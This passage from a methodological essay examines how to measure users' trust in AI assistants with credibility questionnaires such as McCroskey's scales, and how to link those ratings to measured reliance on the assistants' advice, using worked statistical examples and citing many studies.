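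People who rate the model and the company on one page may also give them similar scores. Eisend avoided this in his study of mobile phone marketing by having each of 571 German students rate only one source: the manufacturer Siemens, a television star who was its spokesperson, or a saleswoman in an electronics shop. This required a larger sample, with about 190 students for each source. Such data also can't show whether the *same* user trusts the model and distrusts the company. To find that out, it is better to have everyone rate both, in random order and with another task in between.

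### Where to put "reliable"

In 1972 McCroskey, Jensen and Todd counted "reliable" as a character item, but accounts of the 1975 scale list it under competence. Both placements make sense, because the word can describe a friend who keeps promises, which is a matter of character, or a car that starts every morning, which isn't. An assistant is reliable in the same sense as a car, but users talk to it as they would to a friend.

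The choice can decide which dimension seems to matter. Suppose a study has three other competence items and three other character items, and a researcher averages the items in each scale. Items in the same scale correlate at .60 and items in different scales at .40. Each of the six correlates at .30 with the number of answers that users accept, so neither dimension has any advantage. "Reliable" correlates at .50 with each of the six and at .50 with accepted answers. The standardised coefficients are then:

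| Where "reliable" goes | Coefficient for competence | Coefficient for character |
|---|---|---|
| Competence scale | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Character scale | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Left out | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The users, their ratings and their behaviour are identical in all three rows. Whichever scale contains "reliable" seems more than twice as important as the other. R squared is 0.20 for both placements, so the researcher cannot use the equation's fit to choose between them. In the 1972 study character was the best predictor, and "reliable" may be part of the reason.

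In Shang and colleagues' data, "reliable" loaded at 0.91 on the cognitive factor and at zero on the affective one, which separates reliability from warmth. But the cognitive factor contains "honest" too, a character item, so the result also leaves open whether "reliable" measures competence or character.

"Reliable" has another defect as a predictor of reliance because it means "fit to be relied on". A user who has just accepted 18 of 20 answers would look inconsistent if she then called the assistant unreliable, so part of the correlation may come from people describing their own behaviour. "Believable", on the 1975 competence scale, has a similar defect. It is practically the definition of credibility, so it should predict whether people believe a source regardless of how expert they think it is.

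The safest course is to keep "reliable" out of both scales and report it separately. The item is still useful because, for an assistant, it comes closer than most of the other adjectives to an estimate of accuracy, which researchers can compare with how often the assistant was right. Researchers who do include the item in a scale should choose the scale before seeing the data, then publish the coefficients for both placements.

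### Scales made for machines

Other researchers have avoided some of these problems by writing new scales for robots and AI. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, developed for robots, separates performance trust from moral trust, much as McCroskey separates competence from character. The moral items include "ethical", "principled", "has integrity", "authentic" and "candid". The 2019 version has 16 items and lets raters mark any of them as "does not fit".

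Shang and colleagues took 56 adjectives from five older models of trust in people and technology and reduced them to 33 pairs. They then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant read two short descriptions of human or AI agents, such as a medical diagnostician or a study tutor. After quality checks, 151 people remained. The researchers dropped six pairs that did not belong clearly to one factor, including "sincere" and "benevolent", which left 18 pairs on the cognitive scale and 9 on the affective one.

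Internal consistency was very high, with an alpha of .98 for the cognitive scale and .96 for the affective one. This is partly due to the number of items. An 18-item scale reaches .98 when its items correlate at about .73 on average, and half as many items with the same average correlation would still give .96, so the scale is probably longer than it needs to be. The agents were also deliberately good or bad, and nearly all the ratings rise and fall together when descriptions switch between a careful expert and a careless one. The ratings would probably correlate less if people rated ordinary assistants, most of which are fairly good.

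The two factors correlated at .78, which is high enough to cause the same trouble with regression coefficients as McCroskey's dimensions. The overlap also appeared in a later test by Shang and colleagues, who showed 44 people two conversations in which a lonely user asked a chatbot for help. One chatbot was warm and the other was cold. The warm chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale, but also 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale.

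Shang and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure chosen in advance fits the data. They report it with the study of the lonely user, but they probably tested all 33 original pairs on the same responses that had suggested two factors. If so, it was not an independent check. The test had 494 degrees of freedom, which matches a two-factor model with 33 pairs, while the final 27 pairs would give 323. Their RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.082, which fits their other figures only if the sample was about 300. The first study had 302 responses, and the lonely-user study had 88.

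Shang and colleagues' comparison with Malle and Ullman's moral items is more informative. In that study, 168 people read conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict, then rated the assistant on both scales. The moral items formed a third factor, separate from the cognitive and affective ones, so people can distinguish an assistant's integrity from its competence when the questionnaire has enough items about integrity. Moral trust did not significantly predict overall trust in the assistant, but the researchers had varied only the assistant's competence and warmth, so readers had little reason to think one version more honest than another. An experiment in which some assistants are caught inventing sources would be a fairer test.

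Yankouskaya and colleagues took a different approach with their Perceived Trustworthiness of LLMs scale, or PT-LLM-8. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most current assistants.) People rate the assistant they use most on eight statements, from 0 to 10. Each statement begins "I trust my primary LLM will", and the eight endings cover these topics:

- accurate and reliable information
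- secure handling of personal data
- unbiased responses
- avoiding harmful content
- good performance across topics
- clear explanations of how it produces responses
- using feedback to correct errors
- compliance with laws and regulations

The eight items formed a single dimension, with an alpha of .90, in a sample of 752 people in the United Kingdom whose average age was 28.6. All of them used an LLM almost daily or relied on one significantly. The scale worked equally well for men and women.

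The single dimension is weaker evidence that users see trust as one thing than it appears. Each topic has only one item, and a factor normally needs several, so privacy or fairness could not have formed a separate dimension. People also answered a general question about how much they trusted the LLM before the eight statements, which may have encouraged them to repeat one overall judgement. The items also mix the model with the company. Yankouskaya and colleagues interpret the statement about feedback as measuring whether developers take responsibility for errors, though it mentions only the LLM.

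| Scale | Items | Samples | Main result | Better choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCroskey and Teven, 1999 | 18 | Various | Three correlated dimensions; alphas usually .80 to .94 | Comparing an assistant with a human adviser, or honesty with competence and goodwill |
| Malle and Ullman | 16 (2019 version) | 168 in Shang and colleagues' comparison | Moral items separate from cognitive and affective ones | The assistant may deceive people or act unethically |
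| Shang and colleagues | 27 | 151, 44 and 168 | Two factors correlated at .78; alphas .98 and .96 | Emotional support, or any study of warmth |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 8 | 752 | One dimension; alpha .90 | Large surveys of regular users that need one overall score |

The PT-LLM-8 covers privacy and safety, which McCroskey's scales omit, so it is useful for tracking public opinion. It suits laboratory experiments less well, because someone who has used an unfamiliar assistant for ten minutes has no basis for judging how it handles personal data. The labels on other short AI scales need to be read as carefully as McCroskey's. For example, one of the two dimensions of the Trust-In-LLMs Index is labelled "reliance", although the index is a questionnaire and does not record what users do.

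The PT-LLM-8 and Shang and colleagues' scale are unsuitable for a study of which dimension predicts reliance, because the first produces only one score and the second puts honesty and competence in the same factor. That leaves McCroskey and Teven's 18 items or Malle and Ullman's 16. The advantage of McCroskey and Teven's items is that they include a separate goodwill scale. They also use the same format as the four composure items from 1975, so both sets fit on one page.

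## Scoring the answers and checking that the dimensions hold

On the 1999 form, some adjective pairs have the favourable word on the left, next to the 1, and others have it on the right, next to the 7. Before adding up the answers, a researcher has to reverse the nine items with the favourable word on the left (1, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 16) by subtracting each answer from 8, so a 1 becomes a 7 and a 2 becomes a 6. McCroskey's form marks these items in bold, but the bold is easily lost when someone pastes the text into survey software, so it is safer to check each pair of adjectives.

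Each dimension has six items:

- competence: 1, 2, 7, 11, 13 and 16
- goodwill: 3, 5, 8, 9, 15 and 18
- trustworthiness: 4, 6, 10, 12, 14 and 17

The totals run from 6 to 42, and a user who marks 4 throughout gets 24. Here are one invented user's answers on competence:

| Item | Left end (1) | Right end (7) | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intelligent | unintelligent | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | untrained | trained | 6 | 6 |
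| 7 | inexpert | expert | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | informed | uninformed | 1 | 7 |
| 13 | incompetent | competent | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | bright | stupid | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | | 22 | 36 |

The user's score of 36 after recoding reflects her high opinion of the assistant, but her raw answers add up to only 22, which would put her slightly on the unfavourable side. Three of the six items in each dimension need reversing, so without recoding, a user who gives the best possible answer to every item scores 24, the same as a user who gives the worst. The mistake shows up in alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency. If the six items correlate at .60 when scored properly, forgetting to reverse three of them gives an alpha of −1.8.

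The mixed layout also helps to catch careless users, because anyone who clicks the same number for every item, whatever the number, scores exactly 24 on all three dimensions. Researchers should decide before collecting data whether to drop these users.

Averages are often more convenient than totals. If the user above had skipped "informed", her total would have fallen to 29, but the average of her other five scores would be 5.8, close to the 6.0 she gets with all six. Averages also put the four composure items from 1975 on the same 1-to-7 range as the other dimensions, whereas the composure total can only run from 4 to 28.

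McCroskey's rule in *Source Credibility Measures* against adding up the dimensions applies to this user too. If she gives the assistant 28 for trustworthiness and 21 for goodwill, her total of 85 out of 126 looks mildly favourable and hides her opinion that the assistant is very able but doesn't much care about her.

### Why a high alpha is not enough

When the items of a scale have similar spreads, alpha depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r:

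alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

McCroskey's usual range of .80 to .94 therefore corresponds to average correlations of .40 to .72 among the six items. Alpha can also be used to estimate the typical error in one person's score, which is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − alpha). If competence totals have a standard deviation of 6 points, the typical error is 2.7 points when alpha is .80 and 1.5 points when it is .94, so two users who score 34 and 36 may well have the same opinion.

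Researchers need to compute alpha for their own users because it can vary widely between groups. A six-item French questionnaire on trust in virtual agents had an alpha of .71 among 318 patients with sleep disorders. In *Factors influencing acceptance and trust of chatbots in juvenile offenders’ risk assessment*, students answered the same questionnaire about a training chatbot, and alpha was .30. That implies the items were barely correlated, at about .07 on average. One possible reason is that a benevolence item asks whether the interview was pleasant, and a student could find a chatbot well-meaning but tedious. The scoring may also have been wrong, because the paper describes answers from 1 to 5 and totals from 0 to 18, but six such answers add up to between 6 and 30.

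A low alpha is a clear warning. A high one is harder to interpret, because it doesn't establish that competence and character are different things, or even that the items of one scale measure the same thing. Suppose a questionnaire has six competence items and six character items, and items within a scale correlate at .60. The correlation between a competence item and a character item could be anything from zero to .60:

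| Correlation between items of different scales | Alpha of each scale | Alpha of all 12 items together | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .90 | .82 | 0 |
| .30 | .90 | .90 | .45 |
| .60 | .90 | .95 | .90 |

In the top row, competence and character are unrelated, yet the 12 items together have an alpha of .82, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a good scale. In the bottom row, all 12 items measure one thing, and only random error keeps the two scores from correlating perfectly. Each scale has an alpha of .90 in every row, so readers can't tell which row applies if a researcher reports only those two alphas.

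Real data show the same pattern. *Development and psychometric validation of the AI chatbots acceptance and perception scale* separates ease of use, usefulness, trust and accessibility, with alphas between .73 and .89. Alpha for all the items together is higher, at .927. But a chatbot can be accessible without being trustworthy, so the high overall alpha is no reason to merge the four subscales.

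*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a study of flattery by language models, combined seven adjective pairs, including "reliable", "informed" and "expert", into one score for cognitive trust. The score was very consistent, with an alpha of .96, which means the items correlated at about .77 on average. But if a flattering assistant scores lower, nobody can tell from the score alone whether users thought it less expert or less dependable.

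Alpha can also be high when a scale's items may not measure what its label says. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans see scientists, measured goodwill with nine items and found alphas of .92 and .87 for scientists working on two topics. The nine include "Empathetic" and "Selfless", but also "Shares Accurate Information" and "Creates Accurate Knowledge", which sound more like competence. People who admire scientists probably agreed with all nine, which would raise alpha.

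### The quarrel over factor structures

In the 1970s, communication researchers argued about whether credibility had a fixed set of dimensions. Raymond Tucker questioned McCroskey's early scales in 1971, arguing that dimensions found with some speakers and raters might not hold for others. Ronald Applbaum and Karl Anatol then reported that the dimensions changed with the speaking situation. In 1976 Gary Cronkhite and Jo Liska criticised the practice of using factor analysis to find these dimensions, because the result depends on the source, the raters and the pool of adjectives.

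All three influences plausibly apply to AI assistants. Users of a medical assistant may worry more about its honesty than users of a recipe assistant do. Programmers may judge a model's skill separately from its maker's motives, while newcomers may have only a general impression. The researcher's choice of adjectives can also affect which dimensions appear.

The item pool affects the results partly through the number of items on each topic. Suppose a questionnaire has six competence items and three composure items, items on the same topic correlate at .60, and the two topics are unrelated. The competence factor then accounts for 44 percent of the variance in the ratings, and the composure factor for 24 percent. With three competence items and six composure items, the percentages swap, although nobody's opinion has changed. A factor's share of the variance in the ratings is therefore a poor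 measure of its importance to users. The 1972 claim about competence and character is less open to this objection, because it concerns the variance in what people expected to do.

In their 1972 study, McCroskey, Jensen and Todd grouped one sample's items according to the factors found in another sample. The ratings predicted people's answers about as well as they had before the regrouping. So even if the factors vary from group to group, the variation may have little practical effect.

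The result is believable, because regrouping a few items hardly changes the scores. For example, if a researcher takes a six-item competence scale whose items correlate at .60 and replaces one with a character item that correlates at .40 with the others, the old and new scores correlate at .97, so they are bound to predict almost equally well.

But the ranking of the dimensions can change even when the ratings predict reliance equally well. When "reliable" moved from the competence scale to the character scale in the earlier example, R squared stayed at 0.20 while the coefficients changed places. A researcher who only wants to predict reliance can therefore use McCroskey's grouping with little risk, but one who wants to know whether competence or character matters more has to check that the grouping fits the people and assistants in the study.

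### Testing the dimensions on AI assistants

The choice of assistants matters most, because users can't show that they distinguish competence from honesty if the assistants they rate never differ in only one of the two. Suppose that among users of any one assistant, competence and character scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at .80, mainly because some users like the assistant more than others do. Psychologists call this a halo effect, meaning that a general impression colours every rating. The correlation across the whole study then depends heavily on the assistants:

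| Assistants in the study | Correlation between competence and character |
|---|---|
| One | .80 |
| Two, one of them rated two points higher on both dimensions | .90 |
| Four, covering every combination of high and low competence and high and low character, with high and low two points apart | .40 |

The raters are equally prone to halo effects in all three studies, but competence and character look like one dimension with two assistants and clearly separate with four. A researcher could create four suitable assistants by independently varying whether they make factual mistakes and whether they hide the fact that a shop pays for their recommendations. Users would have to find out about the payment for it to affect their ratings.

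A study with all four combinations shows whether users can distinguish competence from character, but not necessarily whether they do so in everyday use, because assistants on the market that are good or bad on one dimension may be the same on the other. The correlation between the two scores is therefore worth reporting within each assistant as well as across all of them.

The next step is an exploratory factor analysis with oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate. This rotation also works if the factors are unrelated, because their estimated correlation will then be close to zero. To decide how many factors to keep, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used parallel analysis on ratings of a chatbot on 30 trial items. Parallel analysis compares the real data with random data of the same size and keeps only the factors that account for more variance than the corresponding factors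 in the random data.

Parallel analysis can miss a real dimension when dimensions overlap. If items from different scales in the 12-item alpha table correlated at .50, the second component would account for as much variance as one item. Random data from 200 people would produce a second component worth about 1.3 items, so parallel analysis would keep a single factor, even though the questionnaire measures two dimensions that correlate at .83 once random error is removed.

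Confirmatory factor analysis tests more directly whether the dimensions are separate. For the 1999 scale, the researcher fits one model with three correlated factors and another in which all 18 items depend on a single factor. The second model is the first with all three correlations fixed at 1, so the difference between them has three degrees of freedom. If chi-square, a measure of misfit, is more than 7.8 higher for the single-factor model, the usual test rejects that model at the 5 percent level. With thousands of users, the test may reject it even when the factors correlate at .97 and are, for practical purposes, one dimension. The paper should therefore report the correlations along with the test.

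The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), a simpler statistic, divides the average correlation between items of different scales by the average correlation between items of the same scale. In the three rows of the alpha table, the ratio is 0, .50 and 1. Researchers often take a value above .85 or .90 as a sign that two scales are too similar to treat as separate. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, a study of a World Health Organization chatbot, reports HTMT ratios as well as alphas and factor loadings, so it is a better model than most for reporting a scale.

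*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) reports a test of this kind on the text of AI answers. People rated four texts on 11 items covering competence, trustworthiness, clarity and engagement. Competence and trustworthiness correlated at .68, so they shared about 46 percent of their variance. Each explained a larger share of the variance in its own items, 60 percent for competence and 76 percent for trustworthiness, and the study concluded that they were distinct. This is encouraging, but the participants were judging texts, and someone who talks to the same assistant every day may form a stronger general impression of it.

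Even if the three-factor model fits better than the single factor, a general impression could still lie behind the ratings. Three dimensions have only three correlations between them, and a model in which one general factor influences all three uses three loadings to reproduce them. Such a model normally fits exactly as well as three freely correlated factors, so comparing their fit can't show which is right. The four composure items add a fourth dimension, which makes the general factor testable because four loadings then have to reproduce six correlations. This is a good reason to include composure even if a researcher has little interest in whether assistants seem calm.

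On the 1999 scale, trustworthiness and goodwill are perhaps the most likely pair to merge into one factor. Hanimann and colleagues note that some scholars count goodwill as part of trustworthiness. *There is not one public* drew on earlier research on scientists that had found openness, benevolence and integrity in a single factor. *Can users trust AI doctors?* combines trustworthiness and goodwill by defining perceived honesty as both telling the truth and taking users' interests into account. If the two merge for AI assistants, the researcher should say so and avoid interpreting their separate coefficients.

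The layout of the page may also produce a factor. If items 1, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 16 group into one factor, some users probably didn't notice which end of each scale was favourable, because the position of that end is all those items have in common.

Any structure found this way needs to be tested on a second sample, because the analysis can fit chance patterns in the first. Lambert and Newman (2022), in *Construct development and validation in three practical steps*, call for independent samples and for checks that a measure works equally well in different subgroups. The subgroup check is especially important when comparing an assistant with a human adviser. If users rate software 1.5 points lower on "cares about me" simply because they think software can't care about anyone, the assistant's average goodwill score will be 0.25 points lower, even among users who think it serves them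 just as well as an accountant would.

### How researchers have scored machines

Researchers applied measures made for people to bots well before ChatGPT. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Is that a bot running the social media feed?*, found no difference in source credibility between a human and a bot on Twitter. Equal ratings indicate equal credibility only if participants interpreted the items the same way for both. If "honest" meant "sincere" for the human and "accurate" for the bot, the two averages measured different things and matched by coincidence.

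The clearest use of the full 1999 scale on a machine is a robot experiment. Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *The robotic mentalist*, had 200 people, mostly students at a German university, ask a humanoid robot called Pepper for gift ideas while an experimenter secretly controlled it from the next room. Some participants read that Pepper could understand other people's beliefs, and others that it couldn't. Half also learned that a company selling the gifts was behind it. The researchers followed McCroskey's rule and reported an average for each dimension in each of the six groups:

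| Dimension | Alpha | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | .76 | 5.41 | 5.80 |
| Trustworthiness | .77 | 4.42 | 5.02 |
| Goodwill | .69 | 4.30 | 4.79 |

All three alphas are below McCroskey's usual range. Items such as "cares about me" may mean different things to different people when the source is a robot, and translation may also have lowered the alphas, since the experiment was in German. Finkel and Krämer report the scale's alphas but no factor analysis, so it is unclear whether these students judged Pepper on three separate dimensions.

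The averages can't show whether the three scores measure separate dimensions. Competence scored more than a point higher than goodwill, but people may find it easier to call a robot "bright" than to believe that it cares about them. One overall impression could then produce all three scores, with goodwill always lowest.

Slightly better evidence that the dimensions differ is that the two pieces of information had a significant joint effect on trustworthiness and on goodwill. Among people who read that Pepper had interests of its own but no insight into other minds, trustworthiness fell from 5.02 to 4.42 when the company was involved, while competence fell only from 5.80 to 5.53. It makes sense that a sales motive would affect trustworthiness more than competence. But the pattern didn't match the researchers' prediction, and neither piece of information had a significant effect by itself,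 so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

A much larger experiment also measured two dimensions, competence and benevolence, on separate scales, though apparently without McCroskey's items. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, then asked them to rate the source. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. If people rate one source higher on both scales, this could be a halo effect, or they may believe that the source is both better trained and kinder. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the labels changed everything about the source at once.

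Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, showed 165 people videos of a talking hospital avatar that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They cited competence, character and sociability as the sources of credibility, but measured trust as the average rating of three statements from another questionnaire: that the agent always gives good advice, that it acts truthfully, and that the user can rely on it. The first statement is about competence, the second is about character, and the third is close to reliance.

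Participants rated their trust in an avatar on a scale from 0 to 6. Average trust was 3.92 for the video in which they imagined being a patient awaiting hip surgery and 4.31 for the one in which they imagined being a relative of someone with delirium. A single trust score can't show whether they found the avatar more expert or more truthful in the second video. The score also depended on which items were used, since a one-item version of the trust measure gave 3.65 for the patient video.

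Recent chatbot studies have mostly used scales other than McCroskey's credibility scales. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) measured perceived intelligence with five adjective pairs from the Godspeed questionnaire, which was developed for robots. The pairs include "competent" and "intelligent", which are also on McCroskey's competence scale. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) used McCroskey and colleagues' scale of social attraction, with items such as "Drew is pleasant to be with" (Drew was the chatbot), but took its items on expertise and trustworthiness from other researchers. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people rated a chatbot on a version of Malle and Ullman's trust measure, with its moral and performance parts.

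The 1999 scale remains popular in neighbouring fields. *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content*, a review of health communication research, found it in six papers, more than any other credibility scale. The review gives a single alpha of .94 for the scale, although each of its three scores should have its own alpha.

Very few studies of machines have tested whether McCroskey's dimensions hold, and a published test of all 18 items on a current AI assistant is hard to find. Researchers who have already collected such ratings could run one without recruiting more participants. A sample like Finkel and Krämer's would be about large enough for a first comparison of three-factor and one-factor models, although the three-factor model is unlikely to fit better when the ratings cover a single robot that nearly everyone found competent.

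## Measuring what users do with the advice

To find out whether the ratings predict reliance, a researcher also has to record what the same users do with the assistant's advice.

Most experiments use a design called the judge–advisor system. The user answers a question, sees the assistant's answer, and then answers again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first, which separates users whom the advice persuaded from users who already agreed with it. There are three common measures:

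| Measure | Calculation | Fits best when |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice, divided by all answers | Users answer only once |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the advice, divided by first answers that differed from it | Users choose between fixed options |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | Users estimate a number |

Suppose a user's first answers match the assistant's on 70 of 100 questions, and she changes 12 of the other 30 to match. Her agreement is 82 percent, but her switch fraction is 40 percent. The switch fraction better measures the assistant's influence, but it is harder to interpret when the users are experts. They may disagree with the assistant mainly when it is wrong, and so have good reason not to switch.

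Weight of advice also captures partial changes. If a user first estimates 40, the assistant advises 60, and the user settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it completely. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction, which would give 1.33 here.

The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. A user who moves from 59 to 62 after seeing 60 gets a weight of 3. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* sets weights above 1 to 1, as is common, and reports that they occur in about 6 percent of cases in the literature. The paper also uses absolute differences, which hide movement away from the advice. A user who goes from 40 to 35 after seeing 60 has a weight of −0.25, but the absolute version gives 0.25, the same as for a user who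 goes from 40 to 45.

An average weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30 percent of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70 percent of the time and otherwise adopts it completely. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, then revise their estimates after seeing a machine's. Each person did many similar trials, so the researchers could analyze individuals separately, and they found that simple averaging best fitted most people's answers. Ten questions per user would probably be too few to tell which strategy each one used.

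Weight of advice is higher when people think better of the adviser. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice even when the adviser's description suggested low quality, compared with 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested good quality.

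### Accepting right and wrong advice

Agreement, switch fraction and weight of advice measure how much people rely on an assistant. To judge whether they should rely on it, the researcher also has to know which advice was right. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that users accept, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject. The man with the tax return accepted four of six wrong answers and rejected no right ones, so his overreliance was 67 percent and his underreliance was zero.

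Here are two invented assistants that each answer 100 questions:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 73 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 30 |
| Total acceptance | 80% | 78% |
| Overreliance | 7/10 = 70% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Underreliance | 17/90 = 19% | 12/60 = 20% |

Assistant B is wrong four times as often as Assistant A, yet users accept its advice almost as readily. The overreliance rates are also close, but B's users accept 30 wrong answers, compared with seven for A's users. A report should therefore give the counts as well as the rates.

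Users can also make mistakes by rejecting advice. If every question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is right, so A's users get 76 questions right (73 + 3) and B's get 58 (48 + 10). Both groups would have done better by accepting everything. A's users lose more because they reject 17 right answers and only three wrong ones.

Real data show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7 percent, so they rejected 28 percent of the right advice (underreliance) and followed 61 percent of the wrong advice (overreliance). The study counts reliance as appropriate when people follow right advice or override wrong advice. With more detailed advice and explanations, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. But always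 following the AI would have scored 75 percent, so the score can rise simply because people follow the AI more. This apparently happened here, since the added detail did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

Underreliance can also be misleading if it ignores users' first answers. Suppose A's users had already reached 60 of its 90 right answers before they saw them, and kept them all. Only the other 30 could have helped, and users accepted 13 of those. They turned down more than half of the useful advice, though underreliance was only 19 percent. For this reason, ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used relative AI reliance, which counts only questions where the user started out wrong and the assistant was right. Nine used relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that users kept when the assistant was wrong.

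Definitions of overreliance also vary. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right first answers that users changed to wrong ones because of the advice by the number of initial disagreements. Suppose B's users accepted 30 wrong answers but had already given 24 of them before seeing the advice, and they initially disagreed with B on 30 questions. Overreliance by that formula is 6/30, or 20 percent, instead of 75 percent. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking the denominator each one uses.

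### How the design can distort the link with ratings

Payment affects how often people accept advice, even if they trust the assistant just as much. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why with a simple model. Suppose a right answer earns a reward, a wrong one costs a penalty, and working out the answer alone takes effort. A rational user accepts the advice when

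assistant's chance of being right ≥ user's chance − effort / (reward + penalty)

If the reward is 6 pence, there is no penalty, and the user values the effort at 1.2 pence, the last term is 0.2. A user who would be right 75 percent of the time alone should accept an assistant that is right only 55 percent of the time, even if she correctly believes it is less accurate than she is.

Holstein and colleagues tested payment schemes on 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for solving the image without accepting the AI's suggestion. The third group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The first group accepted 50.5 percent of suggestions without trying the image themselves, the second 13.0 percent and the third 19.9 percent. Accuracy hardly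 differed, at 64.3, 63.2 and 65.3 percent.

Reliance fell less than it appeared to, because some people chose to solve the image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Counting clicks on the accept button would have missed this copying, which occurred at a rate of 45.4 percent with the fixed bonus and 17.3 percent without one.

Low pay for accuracy can weaken the correlation between ratings and reliance, since people may accept an assistant's answers to save effort, whatever they think of it. A bonus for correct final answers, however the user reached them, gives people a reason to act on their opinions. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reports bonuses in 52 of 97 studies of decisions made with AI. Eight of the 97 didn't mention payment, and only 12 discussed how it might have affected the results.

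Overreliance can be measured only on wrong answers, so their number matters. If an assistant is right on 90 percent of 20 questions, each user sees two wrong answers and can score only 0, 50 or 100 percent on overreliance. Suppose users' true tendency to accept wrong advice averages 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and correlates at .50 with their competence ratings. The observed correlation would be about .22 with two wrong answers per user and about .37 with ten. A researcher could easily mistake a correlation weakened by measurement noise for evidence that ratings don't predict overreliance.

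Getting ten wrong answers from a 90 percent accurate assistant takes 100 questions, which is too many for most participants. Researchers can plant errors instead. In the chat experiment *Is That Clear?* (2026), every participant saw three replies, two of which each broke one of the user's requirements. But users who notice that an assistant is often wrong will probably rate it lower, so the results may not apply to a more accurate one. Counting all accepted answers doesn't solve the problem, because when an assistant is usually right, the total mostly reflects how people treat right advice. For assistant A, 73 of the 80 accepted answers were right.

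The timing of the ratings also affects what they measure. Before the task, users who have never tried the assistant can rate only its description or their opinion of AI in general. Afterwards, they may rate it highly to justify having accepted its answers. A good compromise is to collect the ratings after a first block of questions and use them to predict reliance in a second block. Filling in 18 items about competence and honesty may make people more careful, so it helps to have a randomly chosen half rate the assistant only at the end. If the two groups rely on it equally in the second block, the questionnaire probably didn't affect their behaviour.

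Researchers also have to decide whether to reveal the right answers. Love and colleagues revealed them after every trial so that people could learn how accurate they and the machine were. With feedback, users who see several errors early may rate the assistant lower and accept less of its advice. Ratings and reliance will then correlate partly because of the order of the questions. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the questions in the same order. Without feedback, only users who know the subject will notice the errors. They may rate the assistant lower and reject more of its advice, so measuring users' knowledge separately is useful.

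### Open conversation

Multiple-choice questions make reliance easy to count, but people mostly use assistants by chatting with them, and the accuracy of the advice can differ between the two formats. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models got 86.9 percent of questions right in multiple-choice form, but 70 to 71 percent of the same questions when they had to write their own answers. A researcher who used the multiple-choice figure in a study of open chats would overstate the accuracy of the advice users received.

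*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions into tasks that people solved by chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. On their own, the models differed by 25 percentage points in accuracy. The gap between their users was only nine points when people went straight to the chatbot, and five when they had to answer before chatting. People sometimes left out information the model needed, but they also caught some of its mistakes. The smaller gap among people who answered first suggests that asking for an initial answer, as most measures of reliance do, may change how people use the advice.

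Ratings and acceptance can also correlate because some users get better answers than others. Someone who asks clear questions, for example, gets more useful answers, so she rates the assistant higher and accepts more of what it tells her. To rule this out, the researcher has to grade the answers each user received and compare users whose answers were about equally good.

Acceptance is also harder to define in a conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask whether a user who agrees with a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation has relied on the model. They suggest measuring how much of the model's output ends up in the user's work, for example by counting the edits between the user's draft and final version. For factual questions, a researcher could mark each claim in a reply as right or wrong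 and see which ones the user repeats. If a reply contains four right claims and one wrong one, a user who repeats only the right ones has relied on it well, but an accept-or-reject measure couldn't classify her response properly.

A count of accepted claims can't distinguish users who thought about the advice from those who simply complied. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to outcome measures in general. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend also recording whether users open sources and ask follow-up questions.

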